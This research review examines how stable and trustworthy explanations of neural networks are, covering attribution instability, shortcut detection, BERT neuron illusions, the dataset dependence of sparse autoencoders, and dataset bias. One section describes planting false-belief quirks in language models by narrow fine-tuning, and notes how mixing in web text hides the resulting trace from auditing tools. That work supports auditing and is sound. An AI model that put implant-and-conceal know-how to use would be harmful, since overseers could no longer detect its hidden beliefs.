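*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that some instability is unavoidable if two features are closely correlated. According to the paper, no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable after retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features.

Suppose two equally accurate credit models use correlated information, and one relies more on income while the other relies more on the ratio of debt to income. No ranking of these two features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other. A stable ranking has to give the same order for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied.

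If the two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. A proof-checking program has verified the theorem but not the dataset survey, which comes from a preprint by independent researchers. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the order is unclear.

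Instability also depends on how detailed the explanation is. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, a 2026 study of neural networks that plan delivery routes, compared four retrained copies of each network. The stop with the highest attribution was the same in about half of the comparisons, but the dominant family of features was the same in roughly 63% to 99% of them. (Features in sparse autoencoders vary with the random start too: *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 54.5% to 91.8% of them, with the fewest in the largest dictionary.)

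Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a way to decide how much detail to trust. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two features is

d = 1 − (area that both distributions cover) / (area that at least one covers)

so it is 1 if the distributions never overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all at least a chosen distance apart. For heart disease data and a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74% of the patients.

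The definition, taken literally, can count a feature whose rank is uncertain. Suppose the water always scores about 0.6, while the bill and the feet both vary between 0.2 and 0.3. If the bill has the slightly higher average, k is 2 because the scores of the water and the bill are far apart, even though the feet could just as well be second.

Conti and colleagues never retrain the model. Plain gradients have no random component, so they give the same scores in every run and do perfectly on this test. After retraining, however, the same top three features returned in only 7% of the loan cases. The same calculation would measure retraining stability if the 50 scores came from 50 retrained networks.

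### Are explanations less stable for hard samples?

The closest evidence comes from a single training run. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, save copies of a network during training, calculate a gradient map for each image from every copy, and measure how much each pixel's gradient varies between copies. They average this over the pixels and adjust for differences between classes.

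Images with high scores late in training often had cluttered backgrounds, unusual viewpoints or partly hidden objects, and networks misclassified them the most. When Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker shuffled the labels of 20% of the training images, forcing the network to memorise them, those images had significantly different scores from the rest. The explanations of hard and memorised images thus tend to keep changing after those of easy images have settled.

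During the first three passes over the data, the pattern was reversed, and images with high scores had lower error rates. Many of the apples with the lowest scores at that stage were red, which Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker attribute to an early colour bias. An image can therefore have a low score when the network relies on a simple cue, as well as when it has learned the object properly.

Independently trained networks gave the images very similar scores, so largely the same images have changeable explanations in each network. The networks could still highlight different parts of those images.

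Explanations of hard samples probably also change more after retraining. If a network recognises a half-hidden sparrow only because it has memorised the photograph, its map should differ from the map of a network that never trained on that photograph. Fel and colleagues could test this directly with their procedure by reporting the distances by sample difficulty. Their averages probably understate the problem, because MeGe includes only images that both networks classify correctly.

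Studies that compare whole datasets offer weaker evidence. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) suggests that the quality of explanations depends more on the complexity of the dataset than on the model's accuracy. It did not test retraining in its correlations between the number of features and its measures of explanations, and most of these correlations were weak to moderate. The strongest, 0.71, was for a measure called complexity, which in this field usually means how widely an explanation spreads importance over the features, so some increase is expected when there are more features.

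### What diversity might do

Fel, Watson, Meyer and their colleagues did not vary the diversity of the training data, so we have to infer from other results how it affects the stability of explanations after retraining. If the photographs were more varied, each one should matter less, so leaving out a fifth of them should change the explanations less. Variation that separates correlated features should also help, because fewer networks with different features would fit the data equally well.

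But low diversity can also produce stable explanations. If every waterbird were on water, most networks might learn to respond to the water, whereas if half were on land, they would have to respond to the bird itself. Explanations could be stable in both cases and least stable somewhere in between, where a few exceptions determine how much a network relies on the background. Leaving out one fold of Waterbirds removes about 11 of its 56 waterbirds on land. Which 11 are removed could affect the explanations more than which landbirds on land are removed.

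### Five networks that all point to the water

If the five-fold procedure were applied to Waterbirds, each network would train on about 3,836 images, and random folds would leave the link between bird and background at about 95% in every training set. All five networks might therefore learn to rely on the water. For a gull at sea, all five would then be right and their maps would all highlight the waves, so MeGe would be high. The explanation would be stable, and also faithful if the networks really did use the waves, but the feature would still fail on a gull in a car park.

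Fel and colleagues' measures would not expose this, because they exclude pairs in which both networks are wrong. If all five networks classified the gull in the car park as a landbird, the image would not count towards either measure. The sanity check with wrong labels does not cover this case either, because networks can learn no general rule from random wrong labels, whereas they can all learn the same rule from a biased background.

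Averaging over 25 networks would not correct a shared reliance on the lake, since it removes only the differences between them. Caraker and colleagues' coin flip applies to interchangeable features, but training often favours the lake over the bird. The average map would then highlight the lake even more consistently. A 1-Lipschitz network could also rely on the lake, because the constraint limits how much its output changes when the image changes slightly, and the lake fills a large part of the image.

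Training settings that make explanations more stable could also make a network rely more on shortcuts. Meyer and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made explanations less stable, whereas Barsbey and colleagues found that it generally made image networks less dependent on spurious features. The two studies used very different data, so both effects would have to be measured in the same networks to test whether this trade-off exists.

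Some direct evidence suggests that signs of a shortcut can be stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the attributions of several networks to locate shortcuts in images. Its main correlations stayed highly stable across different random starts for both ResNet50 and InceptionV3. But the experiment did not change the training sample, and correlations between attribution maps can stay stable even when individual maps vary.

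### Separating a stable shortcut from a stable core feature

To tell the two apart, researchers need to change the background as well as the training sample. They could train the five networks, replace the background of each test image without changing the bird, and measure how much the answers change and how accurate the networks are on the rare combinations. The table shows what they should find in four simple cases.

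| What the networks rely on | Maps across the five networks | Effect of replacing the background | Accuracy on rare combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the bird's shape | Similar | Small | High |
| All on the water | Similar | Large | Low |
| Some on the bill, others on the feet | Different | Small | High |
| Some on the bird, others on the water | Different | Large in some networks | Varies by network |

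Comparing the maps alone can't distinguish the first two cases, and measuring accuracy alone can't show whether a network uses shape or a mixture of bill and feet. Heat maps also show only a location, so two networks with the same map could respond to different things there, such as a wing's outline in one network and its colour in the other.

Retraining the networks on the same images with new random starts would measure how much the maps vary when the data stay the same. Only variation beyond that should count as an effect of the sample. Training other networks on the same number of images, but with bird and background uncorrelated, would show whether the bias causes the reliance on water. If it does, the maps should move from the lake to the bird, and replacing the background should no longer change the networks' answers. Repeating all this with 10, 100 and 1,000 distinct backgrounds,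 while keeping the number of images fixed, would test the effect of background diversity.

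## Can interpretability tools be trusted to show the bias?

Replacing the background of a Waterbirds image tests for a shortcut that researchers already suspect. With most datasets, nobody knows which feature to replace, so researchers want a tool that identifies it. Such a tool might miss the shortcut, or it might give a misleading answer because of the data used to build or run it.

### A copyright tag on horse pictures

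Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known success in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a pretrained deep network that they trained further on these photographs, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both recognized horses very well in the standard test.

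To explain an answer, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's score f(x) and passes it back towards the image, dividing it up at each step, until every pixel p has a share Rₚ:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

The deep network's heat map for a horse picture highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, but the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

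People had found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which takes too long for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps of a class by similarity, so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. For the older classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

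The procedure recovered a shortcut they already knew about and also exposed a new one in the deep network. The network needs square images, so the experimenters had padded the borders of those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of aeroplane heat maps highlighted it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this shortcut.

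Both shortcuts were easy to separate from the rest because the tag sat in a corner and the filling at the edges. A network that recognised horses by the texture of their coat instead of their shape would produce maps that highlight the horse, and grouping them would reveal nothing odd. A person also has to judge each group, and it isn't obvious, for example, whether a classifier that looks for hurdles is making a mistake.

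### Planting a shortcut to see whether the tools reveal it

To measure how many shortcuts a tool misses, which success stories don't show, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They created the shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

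They then checked that the network really relied on the signal. For a class j, the spurious score is

P(network answers j with the signal added | it answered something else without the signal)

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

Four of the explanation methods they tested produce heat maps. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives results for networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, with the tag as the planted signal. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

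| Method | Tagged image: spurious network's map and ideal map | Tagged image: normal network's map and ideal map | Untagged image: maps of the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column of scores shows that the maps highlight the tag when the network uses it and the image contains it. But the normal network's maps also highlight the tag to a considerable extent, although that network ignores it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps were even closer to the ideal map than the spurious network's (0.76 against 0.71). Someone who saw only a map with a bright tag could therefore easily conclude that the network used the tag when it didn't.

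The last column covers the case where nobody knows about the tag and the available images don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no indication of the shortcut, but three of the four methods score below 0.4, so the two networks' maps did differ. Training from a new random start also changes the maps, however, so a difference alone isn't evidence of a tag. And an engineer with one suspect network has no normal copy to compare it with.

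When the signal was a blurred background, the heat maps were unreliable even for people who knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which explains a network in terms of concepts that a person chooses. The person supplies images of a concept, such as stripes, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations from those of other images. The direction that separates them is called the concept's vector. TCAV then measures whether moving the activations along this vector raises the score for a class. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them, but it did not reveal the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the experimenters tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between a spurious and a normal network.

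The remaining method ranks the training images by their influence on an answer. It was useful only if someone chose a test image that contained the signal, which again requires already suspecting that signal.

### Would people reject the faulty network?

In the same study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

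| Explanation shown | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious network. Among those who had not been told about the signals, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating from 4 to 3, which is not a rejection, though the explanations may have made people somewhat more careful. Participants who saw the influential training images were just as hesitant about the normal network as about the spurious one.

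*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown signals and claims that some may be effective.

The results of Lapuschkin and Adebayo are compatible. Lapuschkin and colleagues searched a whole collection in which many horse pictures had the tag, while the images in the hardest of Adebayo and colleagues' tests contained no signal for a heat map to highlight. A tool therefore has a much better chance of revealing the bias if it is used to search the network's training data than if it is used to inspect a few clean examples. False alarms are a problem in both cases, and the way to rule them out is to edit the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari.

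### One neuron, several meanings

People often name a unit after the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues show how much the name depends on where those inputs come from. They ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through BERT, a language model from 2018, and recorded the activations in its last layer.

In one model, neuron 221 responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in three collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those examples alone would suggest that the neuron responds to songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described events and began with a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described somebody pulling an object out of a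 pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To find out how common this was, the experimenters asked people to judge sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted sum of all the neurons), and some were random sentences.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
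|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions, in the second row, is perhaps more worrying, because nobody trained those directions to represent anything. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature exists.

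Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence as a point, with similar sentences close together. Within one collection of sentences, the points farthest in any direction often come from the same neighbourhood, so they resemble each other. Another collection occupies a different region, so its farthest points in that direction share a different topic. In line with this, a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from.

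People's eagerness to find patterns also contributed. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

The neurons did carry some meaning, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common words appeared as a neuron's activity rose. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. In all four collections, it did so for 1.9% of pairs. We would expect about 0.5% if the collections were unrelated, so a few directions do seem to keep their meaning across texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

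### Another set of pictures, another explanation

TCAV and similar methods need pictures in which people have marked the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same method to explain the same network twice, changing only these pictures. They used 19,733 pictures from the ADE20k collection for one explanation and 10,103 from Pascal for the other. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

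The simplest method predicts the network's answer from a list of the objects in the picture. The most important objects for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. For "corn field", the Pascal explanation included a dog. This may be because dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures, compared with 0.5% of those in ADE20k, but an auditor could take it as evidence that the network relies on a shortcut.

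They also used NetDissect, which labels a neuron with the concept that best matches its activity. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Usually the label from one collection did not reach the minimum score in the other, which suggests that most of these neurons were not simply responding to both concepts.

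With TCAV, they calculated vectors for 32 concepts from each collection and compared the two versions. Two vectors pointing in the same direction have a cosine of 1, but the average here was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was −0.02. The vectors still recognised the concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88 on their own collections. When many activations are correlated, quite different weighted sums can separate the same pictures. But TCAV measures what happens when the activations move along one particular vector, so its result can change with the collection even if both vectors recognise rocks well.

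Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing pictures similar to those the network was trained on, which would have prevented the error with the dog and the corn field. This has a drawback when the aim is to find a bias, because such pictures probably have the same accidental links. If every picture with the concept "waterbird" also shows a lake, the vector for "waterbird" may partly represent lakes.

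They also found that the concepts in an explanation were often harder to learn than the class they were supposed to explain. One explanation for "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder to recognise than a bathroom. This casts doubt on what these explanations mean, because the network may well have recognised the room without first recognising any of those objects.

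### The training text of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of concepts from a network's activations, so nobody has to choose them, but the activations depend on the text the network is given. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using the same settings and 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. One was trained on activations from conversations between people and chatbots, and the other on activations from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations each SAE could reconstruct.

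| Training text | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each autoencoder did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but by only about six points. The difference was much larger when Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction" from a few dictionary entries. This direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and the model's activations shift along it before the model refuses a harmful request. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 entries to do better than a single entry from the other autoencoder.

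The entries of the autoencoder trained on conversations were also easier to understand. Two of its three most important entries became active at the end of harmful requests, and the third at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile autoencoder, one of the top three was mostly active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that none of the autoencoder's 32,768 entries represents them.

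Using the right text even helped more than using the right model. An autoencoder trained with conversations and Qwen's base version, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained with the Pile and the chat version.

These are interim results from one small model with one autoencoder for each condition, but the reason for them matters to anyone looking for a shortcut. A spurious feature that is rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no entry of its own, however much the model relies on it. An entry found in one kind of text also may not work in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

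### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only those weights and trained each autoencoder on the same activations in the same order.

Each dictionary entry has an encoder vector, which determines when the entry is active, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries one-to-one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. An entry i counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner j and

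cos(eᵢ, e′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7 and cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7

where e and d are its encoder and decoder vectors and the dash marks the other dictionary.

The autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 dictionary entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, but only 30% of about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. Training more autoencoders slowly increased the share of entries with a counterpart. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

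Many of the entries without a counterpart scored well on an automatic test of interpretability, so they aren't all just noise, although their average score was lower. One entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would be active. The nearest entry in the other dictionary responded to something else. So even if a single autoencoder has no entry for a shortcut, the model may still have that shortcut.

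How much the autoencoders' entries overlap depends on the design. The autoencoders with the lowest overlap use a rule called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active entries. Overlap was higher for older designs, which use ReLU units and a penalty on total activity, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% of entries shared. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

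Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) also measured the effect of the amount of data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for the language model Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means the two pairings agree, and "shared" means both cosines also exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK.

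| Tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

The smaller autoencoder runs already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest one, so good reconstruction is no evidence that someone else would find the same features. Having the same partner also doesn't mean much unless the cosine similarity is high. In one pair with low similarity, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

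Ghosh and colleagues also report a more optimistic finding by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026). The entries that change with the random start carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and groups of them span the same small spaces each time. Suppose one dictionary describes a four-dimensional space with four entries at right angles to each other. Another can describe the same space with four different entries, each with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 to every entry in the first set. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, none of the entries is shared, yet both sets carry the same information. If most of the disagreement is of this kind, a shortcut would still be in the dictionary, but it could be spread over several entries that nobody would recognise as one thing.

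Another experiment in the same study is relevant to the idea that diverse data make features interpretable. Ghosh and colleagues compared activations picked at random with activations picked to be as far apart as possible. In 79% of the comparisons, an automatic test rated the entries from the second method as easier to interpret, although reconstruction got worse. However, this method changed more than diversity; for Gemma, it also raised the average size of the activations by 19% to 29%. The experiment also varied only the autoencoder's data, so it doesn't show how more varied text would affect the language model's own features.

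### Models trained to have a known quirk

To test whether a tool can uncover something unexpected in a language model, researchers often train an existing model a little further on a narrow set of texts. This gives it a known quirk, such as a belief in false facts about baking. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the quirk is suspiciously easy to detect.

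They ran 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the quirk, through the model before and after this extra training (fine-tuning). For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in the activations of a middle layer:

δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

To express this difference in words, they inserted it into the model and recorded which words became likely. For the baking model, these included "culinary" and "masterful". They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the activations while the model was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model wrote something like the heading of a baking manual.

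Next they gave these results to another language model, GPT-5, and asked it to work out the topic of the fine-tuning without any hints. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A separate model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 roughly means that the answer got the general topic right.

| What GPT-5 could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
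| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

So here a tool did reveal a bias that its user didn't know about. One advantage GPT-5 had over Adebayo and colleagues' engineer was that it could compare the fine-tuned model with the original. On ten of the fine-tuned models, it did about equally well when it compared them with a version from before the chatbot training.

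The trace probably appears in unrelated texts for the same reason that networks learn backgrounds. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, and there are no examples on which doing so raises the loss. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three models by replacing the part of the activations along δⱼ with its value from before fine-tuning. The loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models. On ordinary web text, it fell in two, which suggests that the constant signal had been making their predictions there worse. In the third it rose slightly, but about as much as it did after similar replacements along other directions.

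As expected, the trace weakened when Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 fine-tuning texts and mixed in ordinary web text. One web text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced the trace a lot. With equal numbers, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2 for any model tested. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the smallest addition, but the model also became less likely to treat the false facts as true. This problem was smaller in the other two models, although in one of them, Qwen3 1.7B, some telltale words never disappeared completely.

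This makes narrowly trained models doubtful test cases. A tool that identifies their quirk may only be detecting that all the training texts had the same topic. Ordinary chatbot training covers many topics, and Minder and colleagues found that it left little or no detectable trace. They advise people who build narrowly trained models to mix in as much unrelated text as they can without losing the quirk, but warn that other artefacts may remain.

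Similarly, tools that detect a strong shortcut planted in images may do worse on one that a network relies on only partly. Adebayo and colleagues used only networks whose predictions followed the planted signal more than 85% of the time, whereas the Waterbirds network described earlier still classified 60% of its worst group correctly.

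## Does more, broader or better balanced data repair the features?

When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the narrow training data of their language models, the constant trace of the training topic faded. Broader data can therefore change a network's internal activity as well as its answers. Someone training a network on a billion web pictures might hope for a similar effect without extra effort, since so many pictures should include plenty of gulls in car parks.

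### Large collections still differ

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated Torralba and Efros's experiment of training a classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from. They used YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million internet pictures with captions) and DataComp (a billion pictures from a web crawl). A modern convolutional network trained on a million pictures from each identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a tiny network with about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

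Liu and He tested whether the network relied on something trivial, such as how each collection compressed its files, by damaging all the training and test pictures in the same way. Accuracy was still 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with strong noise and 68.4% when they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, which should destroy most traces of compression. They also drew three fake "datasets" at random from YFCC. If there weren't too many training pictures, a network could memorise which dataset each one came from, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The real collections therefore differ in patterns that carry over to new pictures.

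*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes some of these patterns. YFCC has many pictures of outdoor scenes and people interacting, probably because Flickr users upload personal photos. CC and DataComp contain more advertisements and other graphics. DataComp has the fewest different objects per picture, possibly because its makers kept pictures that resemble ImageNet. So a filter meant to improve a collection can pass on the bias of its reference collection.

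These patterns alone don't make a feature unreliable. A collection can be full of outdoor scenes without linking gulls to water, and in Liu and He's task the outdoor scene was a legitimate clue because the label was the dataset itself. A feature can become unreliable when the source of a picture correlates with the label, as the hospital did in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. If an engineer took most waterbirds from YFCC and most landbirds from DataComp, the network could use any of these patterns as a shortcut.

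A network would already have the features for such a shortcut. Liu and He took a network trained on ImageNet without labels, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and trained only a linear probe on top. The probe correctly identified which dataset a picture came from 76.2% of the time. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses the information for anything else.

Liu and He also tested breadth while keeping quantity constant. They trained one network on each of six collections and another on a mixture of the same size, with a sixth of its pictures from each collection. The task was to match altered versions of the same picture, and a lower loss is better. Averaged over all six collections, the network trained on the mixture had a loss of 1.871, and the networks trained on single collections had losses between 1.912 and 2.251. On any one collection, however, the network trained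 on that collection did best. The mixture included pictures from every test collection, so the result doesn't show how well the network trained on it would do on a seventh. The losses also don't show what happened to the features. Madan and colleagues' car experiment, in which units became more specialised as the number of combinations of model and angle increased, is better evidence about the features.

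### Shortcuts without labels

A shortcut links a spurious feature to a label, so one might expect networks that learn without labels to avoid the problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found shortcuts in several of them. These networks turn each image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and two images count as similar if the product Φ(x) · Φ(x′) is large. To explain a similarity, Kauffmann and colleagues apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to each number in the list, for both images, and combine the results:

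explanation = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every part of one image by every part of the other, so the explanation scores pairs of parts, such as the caption in one X-ray and the caption in another.

One test used a COVID-19 dataset built like the one DeGrave and colleagues had studied. A classifier that used the features of PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, which were all negative. On images from the mixed collection that supplied all the positive cases, it reached 75.2% and labelled 40% of the negative images as COVID-19 (about ten of only 25). According to the explanations, PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar because both had writing on them.

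Kauffmann and colleagues also tested three general-purpose networks on ImageNet pictures of trucks and fish. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise that two altered crops come from the same picture. The explanations showed that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of the garbage truck pictures, and that all three networks relied on the people in the fish pictures. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on each network's features, before and after the experimenters removed the link between these cues and the class.

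| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the networks' training method more than their data. Writing in a picture often helps CLIP find the right caption, and a person in the middle of a picture is usually visible in both crops. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was trained on captions that the other two networks never had, so the networks differ in their data as well as their training method.

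Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on pictures of trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. This is stronger evidence about a feature than a rise in accuracy after retraining, because the experimenters changed only the suspect part. However, CLIP would presumably do worse on tasks where it needs to read, such as recognising street signs.

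Better data can even expose a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues tested systems that learn only from photographs of flawless products and then look for manufacturing defects. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. When they switched to a higher-quality method of shrinking the photographs, the F1 of PatchCore, which uses a deep network's features, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The F1 of a simpler system that compares pixels fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The simpler system had relied on fine pixel noise that the better method smoothed away.

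### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models train on far more varied material than any of these networks. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models still learn to link a topic with a sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They took three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model already trained on about 3 trillion tokens, and trained each further on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for example, always used a pattern like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

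They then asked for the same facts in other ways. The table shows how often the chatbot versions gave the right answer.

| Size (parameters) | Wording from training | Same pattern, opposite meaning | Same pattern, nonsense words | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

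Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference, but switching to another pattern cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Larger models did no better, and models still learned the link from a small, uniform dataset after earlier training on trillions of tokens of text.

The last column probably overstates the error, though. Shaib and colleagues deliberately worded every pattern as a neutral statement that one thing is associated with another, so the wording doesn't indicate that the answer should be a country. During training, the pattern was the best clue to the kind of fact required. A model that completes a sentence about Paris differently when the sentence follows the pattern for musical genres is therefore using an association that the experimenters trained it to learn. The second-last column also limits the claim that syntax overrides meaning, since the models mostly failed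 when the pattern was right but the words were nonsense.

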